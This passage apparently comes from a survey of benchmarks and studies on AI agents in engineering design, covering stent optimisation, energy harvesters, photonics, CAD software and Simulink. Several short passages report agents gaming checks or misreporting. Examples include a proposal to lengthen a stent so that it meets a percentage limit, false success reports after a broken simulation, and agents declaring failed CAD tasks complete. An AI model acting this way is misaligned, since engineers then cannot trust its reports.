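The first row probably undercounts the successful designs, because a separate agent had to prepare them for simulation afterwards, and a design counted as a failure if that preparation was incomplete. Astra's zero also needs careful interpretation, because in 43 of its 46 pass-or-fail runs it stopped early and handed over partial results, typically with more than two hours left. It often said that it lacked the evidence to choose the next change.

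A simulator alone was not enough because the agents did not always test everything a design had to do. Astra ran a clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting, ringing and stopping the alarm while the clock kept time, and in the finished design the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. Grok's test of a ratchet screwdriver under load produced invalid numbers. Grok replaced it with a much shorter test that ran properly but no longer checked whether the screwdriver drove anything, although it did not claim that the design worked.

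Extra attempts helped much more when the agent could read the records of its earlier ones. Grok solved 24 of the 46 tasks at least once in eight separate attempts at each, and 36 when it had those records.

The last row of the table shows that Astra and Grok did almost as well without pictures of their designs as with them. They could still measure the geometry with code and read the simulator's numbers, so the result suggests that images add little beyond measurements for this kind of work, not that the models can picture a mechanism from text alone. Astra is strong at reconstructing 3D scenes from images, but it still solved ten fewer tasks than Fable.

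A pass in FunCADBench is limited evidence that a design works. Agents may adjust some operating conditions, and in one wiper task the agent passed with the same parts after requesting gentler motor control and a longer test. Fully simulating the gear teeth in a three-stage gearbox took about an hour and a half for six seconds of motion, while the limit for a test is five minutes. The simulator can therefore replace the teeth with a rule that links the speeds of the gears, so a gearbox can pass without a simulation of its teeth pushing on each other.

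Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed and assembled a few of the designs, including a two-digit counter and a timer driven by a falling weight. They chose these as examples, so the prints don't show how often the designs work when built. Printed parts vary slightly in size and friction, and either variation can jam a latch on a real door even if it slides freely in the simulator.

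## Improving a design with simulation results

The agents in FunCADBench did far better when they received detailed test results for a failed design than when they learned only that it had failed. Those tests took minutes at most, but simulating a part that bends permanently can take hours. A design study may therefore be limited to a few dozen simulations, and the designer has to learn as much as possible from each one.

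### One round of the loop

Starostina and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tube 39 mm long cut into five rings of zigzag struts. Each ring has 12 bends, called crowns. A balloon widens the tube from 16 mm to about 23 mm by bending the crowns open. Magnesium alloys tolerate much less stretching than the metals in permanent stents, so damage tends to begin in the crowns.

Each round has six steps:

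1. The agent studies the results so far, using its own code if it likes.
2. It writes up to three design files. A free check reports whether each one obeys the building rules and how much metal it uses.
3. It submits the designs with its reasons and its predictions of the results.
4. A separate program builds each design in CAD, divides it into about 37,000 small elements and simulates the expansion. This takes about two hours.
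5. The program returns a score, the margin on each limit and the strain in every crown, all as text and tables.
6. The agent compares the results with its predictions and plans the next round.

The agent had 14 simulations, and a design that failed to build or run would still have counted as one of them. Each design's score was the level of permanent strain that only the six most strained of the stent's 60 crowns exceeded, so lower was better. Within small tolerances, the stent also had to stay as wide inside as the original and shorten no more as it expanded. It could not use more metal than the original.

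In the first round, the agent tried three different ideas:

| Design | Predicted score | Simulated score | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stent | – | 0.160 | None |
| Longer straight legs between crowns | 0.146 | 0.136 | Inner width |
| Wider crown tips and shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.167 | Shortening |
| Metal moved along the edges of every crown | 0.141 | 0.121 | Shortening |

The second idea made the stent worse, and the other two worked better than predicted but each broke a limit. The third design shortened by 1.44 mm, over the 1.36 mm limit, but had a little inner width to spare. The design with longer legs was too narrow but shortened by only 1.15 mm. This suggested combining the two changes, and over the next rounds the agent kept the reshaped edges and lengthened the legs, first by 13% and then by 21%. Its best design shortened by 1.20 mm and met the width limit with 0.003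 mm to spare.

That design, the thirteenth, scored 0.1085, 32% below the original's score. Three-quarters of the improvement came from the first round. The model calls cost about $19, and the run took 35 hours.

Building and meshing the same design twice gives slightly different scores, so Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs to measure the effect. They treat any difference below 0.004 as noise. The overall gain is more than ten times that threshold, but the score changes from the small corrections in the last two rounds fall below it.

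### A thousand dimensions

The design file can set about 1,650 values, because every crown can have its own shape, and the agent changed 1,263 of them at least once. Most of its designs repeated two or three crown shapes around the stent, so 27 to 40 numbers were enough to describe each design. A conventional optimiser could search 40 numbers much more easily than 1,650, but an engineer would first have to decide which 40. The agent made that choice itself and revised it during the run.

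Tosca, the industrial program used for comparison, reshapes a part by moving points on its surface. It can handle thousands of points at once, but it moves them in small steps and cannot change proportions such as the length of the legs. With the same budget, Tosca lowered the score by 10% and then stopped improving. When it started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had improved in a single reply, the total reduction was 20%.

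The gap between 32% and 10% probably overstates the agent's advantage, because Tosca was minimising peak stress rather than the score, without taking into account the limits on width and shortening. Two set-ups closer to the real task did no better than the original stent, but Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert with more time might get a good result from Tosca.

Two smaller problems help show where the agent's advantage comes from. Each percentage in the table is the reduction in peak stress or the strain score.

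| Problem | Values to choose | Conventional program | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crown | 4 | 9–15% (Bayesian optimisation) | 10–22% |
| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | 36% (Tosca) | 27–47% |
| Whole stent | About 1,650 | 10% (Tosca) | 32% |

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the earlier results and uses it to choose the next trial. With only four values to set, it competed well with the language models. The models' range for the crown also leaves out ten sessions that ended early, mostly because they reached their spending limit. Those sessions achieved at most 6%. On the plate, Tosca's own demonstration problem, four language models beat Tosca in 9 of 12 runs. The agent's lead was largest where there were far more values than simulations, but the three problems also differ in other ways.

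Only GPT-6 Astra worked on the stent, in one set of development sessions and one clean run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary. The original design came from published research and may have been easier to improve than a good commercial stent. A person also had to write the system of values that describes the stent, and every new kind of part would need its own system.

### Prior knowledge and simulation results

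GPT-6 Astra could have improved the stent from general knowledge and ignored most of the simulation results. To test this, Starostina and colleagues replayed the run up to a certain round, then shuffled the strain results between similar crowns. The shuffled results still looked plausible, but the highest strains were in the wrong places.

After the first round, the agent had to predict the three most strained crowns in each of its next designs. With shuffled results, 14 of its 18 predictions were among the five worst crowns according to those results, and only one was among the five that were actually worst. With the true results, 12 of 18 were among the actual worst five. Later in the run, when the agent was correcting individual crowns, it targeted the ones that were actually strained only if it had the true results. The pattern was consistent, but each version had only two continuations,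 so these figures are not precise.

Knowledge of the physics also mattered. In another test, the model received the same numbers with neutral names in place of every physical description. It moved a link away from a crown where the simulation's artificial supports had raised the strain. The design did not improve and shortened 66% more. The agent's first ideas therefore came mainly from what it already knew about stents, while the later corrections to individual crowns depended on the simulations.

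### Where the loop breaks down

The stent run started with a complete brief and a sound design, and its record of earlier results was reliable. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested what happens when some of these conditions don't hold. Its 763 tasks concern vibration energy harvesters, which power small sensors without a battery. A typical harvester is a cantilever strip with a weight at its tip and a layer that produces electricity when the strip bends.

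The harvester works best when its natural frequency matches the vibration around it. The benchmark calculates that frequency as

f = (1/2π) √(3EI / (mL³))

where EI is the strip's bending stiffness, L is its length, and m is the tip weight plus about 24% of the strip's own mass. By default, f must be within 5% of the surrounding vibration. If the tip weight dominates, making a perfectly tuned strip 3.5% longer uses up that whole margin. A designer who lengthens the strip therefore has to make it stiffer or lighter as well, while keeping stress and movement within their limits.

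The tasks cover four stages of design, each with its own score:

- **Checking the brief.** The model can propose a design, declare the brief impossible or ask for missing information. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model that overuses any of the three.
- **Searching.** The model revises a design using calculated results. The score is the final design's power divided by that of a feasible reference design, or zero if the final design breaks a constraint.
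- **Recovering.** The model takes over after a misleading series of attempts. The score is the share of tasks that end with a feasible design.
- **Selecting.** The model ranks five feasible designs according to stated priorities. The score, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Stage | Tasks | Best of 12 models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the brief | 240 | Qwen3-Max | 0.574 |
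| Searching | 208 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.390 |
| Recovering | 156 | Hunyuan Hy3 | 47.4% |
| Selecting | 159 | GPT-5.4 | 0.887 |

The stages had four different winners, but only Gemini's lead in searching is clearly larger than chance would produce. In each of the other stages, a close rival could easily beat the winner on a new set of tasks. Still, a model's rank in one stage predicted its rank in another poorly, so an engineer choosing a model should test it on the stage it will be used for.

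The errors are more informative than the rankings. When a brief was impossible or incomplete, models started designing anyway 68% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never asked for missing information, but it still chose the right response in 57.5% of all tasks because most briefs were usable. A program that always proposed a design would have scored about the same.

To assess searching, Su and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which a model's final design broke at least one constraint. This share averaged 0.48 across the models and ranged from 0.04 for Gemini to 0.67 for the worst model. Even the feasible designs typically produced only about 36% of the reference power. Returning the original published design unchanged would have been feasible every time and scored 0.31, better than 11 of the 12 models. A conventional optimiser with the same number of trials did worse still,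 scoring 0.10, so the tasks are hard to solve in a few steps.

The recovery tasks measure escaping a bad position separately from finding a good one. A model escapes if at least one of its steps reduces the total amount by which the design breaks its limits. The models escaped in 81% of tasks, but the estimated rate at which they then failed to finish with a feasible design averaged 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escaped in 97% of tasks but finished with a feasible design in 16%. DeepSeek V4 Pro explicitly started again in 99% of tasks and succeeded in 29%.

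The misleading history was part of the problem. On 36 of the recovery tasks, Su and colleagues replaced it with a short summary of the current design, the best feasible design so far and the constraints still broken. The average success rate of four models rose from 50% to 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 31% to 64%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 64%. An engineer can easily apply this finding by starting a fresh session with such a summary when an agent gets stuck.

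Selecting was the models' highest-scoring stage, mostly because of easy pairs. When the order of a pair depended on the stated priorities, the models were wrong about 71% of the time.

Newer models would probably do better on all four stages. Eight of the 12 models ran without their extended reasoning modes, and the four that used them did better on average in every stage except selecting. All the scores come from the simplified beam formulas, so they measure how well models use feedback, not whether the harvesters would work if built.

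### Failures in running the simulation

A model can describe a design correctly and still fail to use simulation results to improve it. In *HALO*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in nanophotonics, the design of structures small enough to control light in ways that ordinary lenses and mirrors can't. A request such as "transmit red light and reflect blue" leaves out most of what a simulator needs, including the geometry, the materials and the angle of the light.

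The researchers first tested whether models could turn a description into a complete specification for the simulator. They compared each model's layout, numbers, materials and search ranges with those in a specification prepared by people. All six models were over 93% accurate. The researchers then ran five models through the full loop on 52 tasks, allowing at most five rounds and one hour per task.

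The loop had three versions. In the first, a fixed workflow, the model only filled in the specification, and ordinary software did everything else in a set order. In the second, an agent decided what to do next but used the same simulation interface. In the third, the agent wrote its own simulation code.

| Model | First specification | Fixed workflow | Agent with the same interface | Agent writing its own code |
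|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 50% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 69% | 69% | 80% |

The first column is not directly comparable with the others because it gives credit for each part of a specification, even though one wrong number can spoil a design. It also covers only variations on 20 tasks from the researchers' own laboratory, which were usually easier than the rest. On those 20 tasks, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 90% of the time in the fixed workflow and 30% as an agent with the same interface. Evidently, it could formulate the designs but often failed to manage the process.

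The causes of failure support this reading. Of the 348 failures across all models and versions, only 49 were mainly caused by a design that missed its optical target. Another 96 ran out of time or never completed their evaluation. Most of the others involved software errors, missing results or a badly arranged search. A better understanding of optics would not have prevented many of these. Stronger models benefited from writing their own code, but the fixed workflow used the fewest tokens per success for every model.

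All the success rates are weakened as evidence because the model that designed the device also wrote the script that determined whether it passed. The script could not change during a run, but an error in interpreting the target could affect both the design and the test.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving an agent records of earlier failures. They chose 16 tasks that it had solved only after several rounds. With three relevant records, it solved 10 of the tasks on the first attempt. Some records came from the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that lessons from one device carry over to another. It does suggest that misleading history, rather than history in general, caused the trouble in VEHBench.

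### Deciding what to simulate

In all these loops, somebody had already decided what the product must withstand or achieve. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) had the agent decide this too. Given only a short description, such as "a park bench", Claude Opus 5.5 had to generate a shape, decide where the object is held, choose the loads and assign materials before running the simulation.

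The agent completed this for 50 objects, at an average of 6.5 minutes and $1.30 each. For a park bench, it applied the load to the seat and backrest and fixed the four feet. It gave a hammer a steel head and a wooden handle. Before the simulation, a script estimated stress and deflection by treating the loaded part as a cantilever, and the agent later compared the simulation results with this estimate. The comparison catches some gross mistakes, but the estimate uses the agent's own loads, so a load that is ten times too small affects both the estimate and the simulation.

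On 47 objects, the calculations agreed fairly well with conventional simulations of the same cases, typically differing by 5–7% in how far the object moved. The choice of case is much harder to check. Luo and colleagues had two panels of language models grade each session, with one panel using models from the same family as the agent. Both panels gave high marks to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects, and to the materials for 19.

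Even those figures are uncertain, because the panels barely agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.19 and 0.25. No human expert graded the sessions. The grades can't support much more than a first indication, which is how Luo and colleagues present them.

Once the load case was set, a numerical optimiser reshaped 17 of the objects, much as a solver chose the robot parts. Under its chosen load, the claw hammer stored 62% less strain energy after reshaping, making it considerably stiffer. But when another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote nine load cases for a hammer, the grips, places and directions differed. Reinforcing a hammer for one of these cases may not help with the other eight.

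Starostina and colleagues tested the same skill on a problem with a known answer. Six language models had to write a complete simulation study for a bar that should stretch as little as possible under a pull. Five of them produced a working study in 10 of 11 sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In three of its other sessions, it reported success with a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing. One of these simulations applied no pulling force, so there was nothing to stretch the bar.

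A more cautious arrangement leaves both the method and the calculations to established procedures. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a trial of this at GKN Aerospace's Swedish engines division, which makes jet engine parts. The agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the incoming data and runs its verified analysis tools. An engineer supervises the agent and approves the result.

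The test concerned the structure at the rear of an engine's turbine. The engine manufacturer had sent new loads, which differed from the previous set in format, units and naming. Any of these differences would have stopped an ordinary script or required someone to edit it. The company also received a separate message with an instruction to multiply all forces in one direction by 1.04. If an agent had overlooked this message, the simulator would have reported no error and produced plausible stresses from forces that were about 4% too low.

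The agent produced correct results in all ten independent runs. This is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence level would take 299 consecutive successes. These figures apply only to this task with these tools and documents.

Pradas Gómez and colleagues also let two engineers work with the agent, and they describe a less obvious drawback. The agent takes over routine data handling, so the engineer spends long stretches supervising it, which can be exhausting. This fatigue is a safety concern because the engineer is the last check in this arrangement.

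### When the simulation omits the effect that matters

Feedback works well for quantities that the simulation reports. When the stent shortened too much, the agent got the exact figure and could correct the design. Models tested on the EngDesign benchmark also improved over ten rounds of feedback. But if the simulation leaves out the effect that would break the part, extra rounds can make the design worse.

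A simulator that does not check buckling would pass the 3 × 119 mm cantilever, which collapses under its 500 N load. An agent trying to save more weight could then move to a 2 × 136 mm bar, which weighs 2.1 kg and passes the same checks but buckles at about 90 N. A larger budget or a better optimiser would only get the agent to the thin bars sooner. The agent needs either a simulation that includes buckling or enough engineering knowledge to add the check itself.

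The stent simulation has a similar gap. Before a stent enters the body, a machine squeezes it onto the balloon, bending the crowns in the opposite direction. The two-hour simulation skips this step and does not calculate damage. A much fuller simulation includes both but took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for one of the agent's designs.

That design, from the development sessions, scored 25% better than the original in the short simulation and 14% better in the full one, which also used a different magnesium alloy. Its most damaged spot had 63% less damage than the original's. But slightly more of its metal passed the threshold at which small voids start to join up (8.6% compared with 7.0%), it needed about 16% more force to squeeze onto the balloon, and some neighbouring crowns touched. The agent could not have corrected these problems, because its results contained no information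 about them. The final design, with the 32% improvement, did not go through the full simulation.

A simulation can also include the right effect but calculate it too coarsely. On the plate with a hole, Tosca created a sharp step in the edge that its model, with 16 elements along the edge, could not resolve. This model gave a peak stress of 95.5 MPa, while a finer one gave 109.4 MPa. The coarse model also made the language models' designs look better than they were, but by less.

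Limits need the same care. Starostina and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-6 Astra's early proposals made the stent longer. This would have helped to meet a percentage limit on shortening without any real improvement, so they set the limit in millimetres.

One practical safeguard is to run the best few designs through a fuller simulation that the agent has not used, so it cannot have tuned them to that simulation. Each run takes more computing, but only a few are needed. Any serious failure then has to go back into the loop as a new constraint. Some effects will still need separate tests. In its final summary, GPT-6 Astra described its results as "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation". Fatigue is a substantial concern for a stent because a pulse of 70 beats a minute would load it about 37 million times a year.

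## How often complete designs meet their specifications

Any improvement in the stent's score counted as progress. Most customers also set a level that the product must reach, so a trial of complete designs has to measure both how good a design is and whether it meets its specification. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Score, validity and pass rate

Suppose two models each make three attempts at designing the cantilever. For each attempt, a program awards 25 points for every limit the design meets (stress, deflection, mass and buckling).

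| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 × 40 mm, bends too far (75) | 20 × 65 mm, too heavy (75) | 3 × 119 mm, buckles (75) | 75 | 0% |
| Model B | 10 × 82 mm, meets all four (100) | No dimensions given (0) | No dimensions given (0) | 33 | 33% |

Model A's average score is more than twice model B's, but only model B produced a bar the customer could use. Partial credit helps researchers tell a flawed design from a useless answer, but it can also hide the size of the flaw. The 20 × 40 mm bar earns 75 points although it sinks almost four times as far as the brief allows.

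All of model A's bars are valid in the loosest sense, because a program can read the dimensions and build the part. The trials use different standards for validity. The check on the 30 robot designs covered only feasibility, VEHBench also measured the power that feasible harvesters produced, and FunCADBench required each mechanism to pass every functional check.

A pass rate also hides how consistent a model is. A model with a rate of 33% might solve a third of the tasks every time, or every task a third of the time. The first model is easier to work with because an engineer can learn which jobs to give it. *Toward Engineering AGI* measures this with the ratio

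R = tasks passed in every attempt / tasks passed in at least one attempt

With three attempts per task, the first model has a ratio of 1 and the second, if its attempts are independent, about 0.05.

### EngDesign, the 2025 baseline

EngDesign, the benchmark in that paper, has 101 tasks in nine fields, from robotics and structures to operating systems. Contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85. Each task has a marking program, which usually runs a simulation, and a reference design that meets all the requirements, so every task can be passed. The models had three separate attempts at each task.

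| Field | Tasks | Best pass rate | Same model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 69% (o3, high effort) | 74 |
| Structures | 13 | 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 55 |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 29% (o3, high effort) | 45 |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% (all models) | 31 at most |
| All nine fields | 101 | 34% (o3) | 49 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both averaged 31 points on the five analog circuit tasks without passing any. With so few tasks, the lack of passes may reflect those particular circuits more than analog design in general. The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of fields. Thirty of the tasks concern computer hardware or operating systems, and only 20 concern mechanical systems or structures.

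OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a consistency ratio of 0.61. This ratio and its pass rate imply that it passed roughly 40–46% of the tasks at least once but only about a quarter of them all three times. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason at length before answering, had a ratio of 0.20.

Four of the models then revised their designs over ten rounds on 71 of the tasks, seeing the score, measurements and error logs each time. o3's pass rate rose to nearly 60%. Some of that rise may come from the extra attempts, since three independent attempts had already produced at least one pass on 40–46% of the full set. The marking program also supplied the feedback, so the models could tune a design to the test. Even so, no model passed an analog circuit task after ten rounds.

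The researchers labelled by hand the failed designs from three models. They often gave one design several labels, so the shares below are shares of labels, not designs.

| Label | Meaning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The model lacks engineering knowledge that the task needs | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Constraint violation | The design breaks a stated limit | 31.9% | 36.0% |
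| Overreliance on prior knowledge | The model applies a textbook solution without adapting it | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination | The model invents an equation, a value or a result | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Computation | The method is right but the arithmetic is wrong | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | | 1.7% | 2.6% |

For the third model, o4-mini, missing knowledge and broken constraints made up about 55% of the labels, and computation errors made up 9%. The low share of computation errors fits the earlier evidence that arithmetic is no longer the main problem. The label "constraint violation" is less informative because it describes what is wrong with the design but not why the model broke the limit.

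In one published example, a vehicle had to start facing west and finish facing north at a point to the south-west, with a minimum turning radius of 8 m. When asked for the length of the planned path, o4-mini gave the straight-line distance, 49.96 m, and estimated its error at about 0.05 m. This answer is wrong because a vehicle cannot turn from west to north along a straight line.

Another example looks like a mistake by the labellers. o4-mini simplified a controller's formula by dividing the numerator and denominator of a fraction by 3.3166. *Toward Engineering AGI* classifies this as both a knowledge error and overreliance on textbook habits, saying that it changes the controller's gain. But the division leaves the fraction's value unchanged, so the controller would behave exactly as before. This doubtful label is a reason to treat the shares as approximate, though it doesn't undermine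 the whole count.

All these results come from models released by spring 2025. They are useful as a baseline but a poor guide to what current models can do.

### PhysDesignBench: valid designs that miss their targets

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on designing photonic chips. These guide light along narrow channels called waveguides, much as ordinary chips guide current along wires. In 16 of the design tasks, the agent receives a specification and has to find its own solution. In the other ten, it receives a published paper about a device and has to recreate the device or improve on it.

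In one design task, an agent must design a chip that separates four wavelengths of light into four outputs. Each output has a pair of tiny rings, and heaters tune the rings to the right wavelength. The agent chooses the size of the rings, the gaps between them and the shape of the heaters and wiring. These choices depend on one another because a heater that tunes one ring also warms its neighbours.

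A design must pass up to 51 checks to count as valid, covering whether a factory could make the layout, whether the optical and electrical connections are right, and whether currents and temperatures stay within limits. One invalid chip met all the manufacturing rules but had two heaters that each touched three separate metal circuits.

Passing requires a valid design that also comes within 5% of every performance target. Each valid design receives a score as well:

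S = 1 / (1 + J/c)

Here J is a penalty that combines the design's shortcomings, and c is a reference value for the task. A perfect design would score 1, a design whose penalty equals c scores 0.5, and an invalid design scores 0.

GPT-6 Astra's design for the four-wavelength chip improved considerably after it first became valid. The early versions overheated. The first valid one had a penalty of 2.58, which corresponds to a score of about 0.40. Astra then made the two rings in each pair unequal to suppress unwanted resonances, which cut the penalty to 0.94. The final design had a penalty of 0.31 and scored 0.85, one of Astra's best scores, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the chip meets every target.

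Momeni and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, five of which appear below. Agents had two hours per task and could run the evaluator up to 40 times on a design task.

| Model | Valid designs (of 16) | Passing designs (of 16) | Passing recreations (of 10) | Mean score, all 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
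| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (maximum effort) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

Three models shared the best pass rate, 5 out of 26 (19%). Across all 11 combinations, 107 of 176 design submissions were valid, but only 17 passed. All 110 recreations were valid, and 25 passed.

Astra produced more than five times as many valid designs as GLM 5.3 Flash, but only one more of its designs passed. Better models clearly got closer to the targets. Astra scored at least 0.5 on nine of the design tasks, but at least seven of those designs failed. A few tasks probably have targets that are easy to meet, while hardly any agent met the targets on most of the others.

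In one of the recreations, Astra missed the specification for a waveguide crossing, where light has to pass straight through an intersection without leaking into the other paths. The target was a loss of at most 0.040 dB, or about 0.9% of the light. After using all 30 evaluator runs for that task, Astra submitted a valid crossing that lost 0.142 dB, or about 3.2%.

The difference would hardly matter in a circuit with one crossing, but if the light had to pass through 50 crossings in a row, 63% of it would get through at the target loss and only 19% with Astra's design.

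Gemini 4 Argon did much better on a beam splitter, which divides light equally between two outputs. It first rebuilt the published shape, whose worst error was 82% of the permitted limit. It then adjusted the shape over more than 20 further tests and reduced the worst error to 42% of the limit.

### How hard the targets are

No engineers attempted the PhysDesignBench tasks under the same limits as the agents, so the 19% result does not show whether the agents are better or worse than people. The experts who wrote the design tasks made a reference design for each one, but they give evidence only that these designs are valid, not that they meet the pass targets. There is better evidence that the recreation tasks' targets can be met, because they come from published devices, although some of the published figures are approximate.

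Three of the design tasks ask for exact values, such as a filter 0.15 nm wide, with no stated tolerance. The 5% allowance widens a permitted range in proportion to its width, so it adds nothing to an exact value. Unless the pass check leaves these targets out, no real design could meet them.

The time limit explains some failures but probably not most. Momeni and colleagues gave GLM 5.3 Flash four hours and 60 evaluator runs instead of two hours and 40 runs. It then produced six valid designs instead of three, but ten tasks still had none. Stronger models might benefit more from extra time, since Astra's designs were still improving near the end of its two hours.

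Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because most models had only one attempt per task. Sonnet 5.5 had three, and its mean score across both kinds of task stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. Its scores on single tasks varied much more. On a chip that separates eight wavelengths, it scored 0.34, 0.12 and then zero. The three leaders had the same number of passes, but Astra's model calls cost about $37 per task, compared with $11 for Opus 5.5 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

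Most invalid designs broke rules on geometry or physical limits. The reasons valid designs fell short are less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the records of 24 recreations that had not beaten the published device, and in 21 it found no mistake apart from departures from the instructions. Nobody checked these reviews against human judgement. If they are right, many agents worked sensibly but did not find a good enough shape.

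### EngiWorld: working in engineers' software

The photonics agents wrote Python code, which suits language models, but many engineers work in large commercial programs, each with its own menus, file formats and conventions. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,301 tasks in 26 such programs, covering CAD, simulation, manufacturing, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. Seven models attempted 306 of the tasks, some by typing commands and others by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard.

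Most tasks are graded pass or fail. A checking program reopens the submitted files and measures them, and the design must meet every criterion to pass. When a task asks for the best possible design, such as the lightest part, only designs that satisfy all the engineering constraints receive a quality score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The overall score, out of 100, averages the two kinds of result.

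| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one named program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Choose a suitable program | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Build a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Optimise a design | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Pass work between several programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Solve a problem with any software | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| All tasks | 306 | 44.7 | 38.6 |

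The optimisation tasks are the closest to synthesis as a whole. Of the 231 attempts by all seven models, 169 scored zero, 53 earned partial credit and 9 earned full marks. Many of the other tasks specify the part fully and test whether the agent can build it, so the overall score of 44.7 mostly measures skill with the software.

Performance depended on whether the agent typed commands or used the screen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 on tasks with typed commands, almost the same as Opus 5, but only 2.0 when it had to use the screen. Agents using the screen often ran out of turns because it can take dozens of clicks to do what a single script does.

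Tasks that required passing work between programs were the hardest, with 6 successes in 168 attempts. In one failure, the drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, a table of circuit-board parameters had the wrong column name, so the next program could not use it. Four of these tasks had a second version that let the agent use any software in any order. The models failed all 28 attempts at the original versions but succeeded in 13 of 28 at the free ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs are the main obstacle. They are probably right, although the free version is also easier to pass because it checks only the final design and not the intermediate files.

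When the two strongest models failed, they had usually declared the task complete, GPT-5.6 Sol in 87% of its failures and Opus 5 in 74%. One agent cut a fluid channel from the wrong face of a part. Another gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the original circuit board, but its final report stated that the design met every requirement. An engineer would find that error only by checking the files. Weaker models more often reached the turn limit, which at least warns the user that the work is unfinished.

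### SimuVerity: models that run but behave wrongly

Simulink is a program in which engineers connect blocks to simulate a machine and its controls, often before anyone builds the hardware. *SIMUVERITY* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 101 tasks in which an agent must build such a simulation from a written specification. In one task, the simulation is of an electric aircraft, and a larger battery has to add both energy and mass. The same coupling limited the quadcopter's flight time. Without it, the simulated aircraft's range would keep increasing with battery size.

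Each submission had to pass three checks: the agent had to deliver a file, the file had to run, and the simulation had to contain the required parts and connections and produce usable results. Submissions that passed were scored on up to six qualities, including accuracy, robustness to changing conditions, and recovery after a disturbance. The agents could run their own simulations but never saw the test conditions.

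| Model | Delivered | Runs | Passes all three gates | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 76% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96% | 48% | 13% | 5.0 |
| Reference simulations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0 |

Opus 4.8's qualifying simulations averaged about 56, so the model lost marks both at the gates and after them. A simulation can pass all three gates and still behave badly, so the 77% is not a pass rate in PhysDesignBench's sense. SimuVerity sets no overall pass mark.

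Its scoring formula is stricter than the cantilever's 25 points per limit. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the scores for each quality, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. With equal weights, a simulation that scores 90 on five qualities and 10 on the sixth gets about 62, compared with 77 under an ordinary average. Two experts who rated 30 of the simulations without seeing the scores ranked them in nearly the same order as the formula did (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

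Structural similarity to the reference was a poor guide to whether a simulation behaved correctly. Experts judged 39 of Opus 4.8's simulations to be built much like the reference, but seven of these scored zero. Two others with a clearly different structure scored 85 and 80. A test that only compared designs with a reference would have misjudged all nine.

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it could not run simulations. On ten tasks that it normally did well, its score fell from 78 to 8, even though it could still build and compile. The choice of tasks may exaggerate the drop, since the model had little room to improve on them, but not by nearly enough to explain it.

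The score does not measure how readable a simulation is. Among 31 of Opus 4.8's simulations that scored at least 70, experts found eight with severely disordered diagrams, in which blocks overlapped and lines were difficult to trace. The experts could tidy these diagrams without changing how the simulations worked, but an engineer who has to check or maintain such a diagram would probably want it tidied first.

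### What the numbers can be compared with

| Benchmark | Best result | What the number measures | Feedback before submission | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign | 34% | Attempts that meet every requirement | None in the main test | 3 |
| PhysDesignBench | 19% | Tasks with a valid design within 5% of every target | Up to 40 runs of the evaluator on design tasks | Usually 1 |
| EngiWorld | 44.7 of 100 | Complete successes, plus quality credit for optimisation | Whatever the software displays | 1 |
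| SimuVerity | 42.9 of 100 | Combined quality, with zero for failing a gate | The agent's own simulations | 3 |

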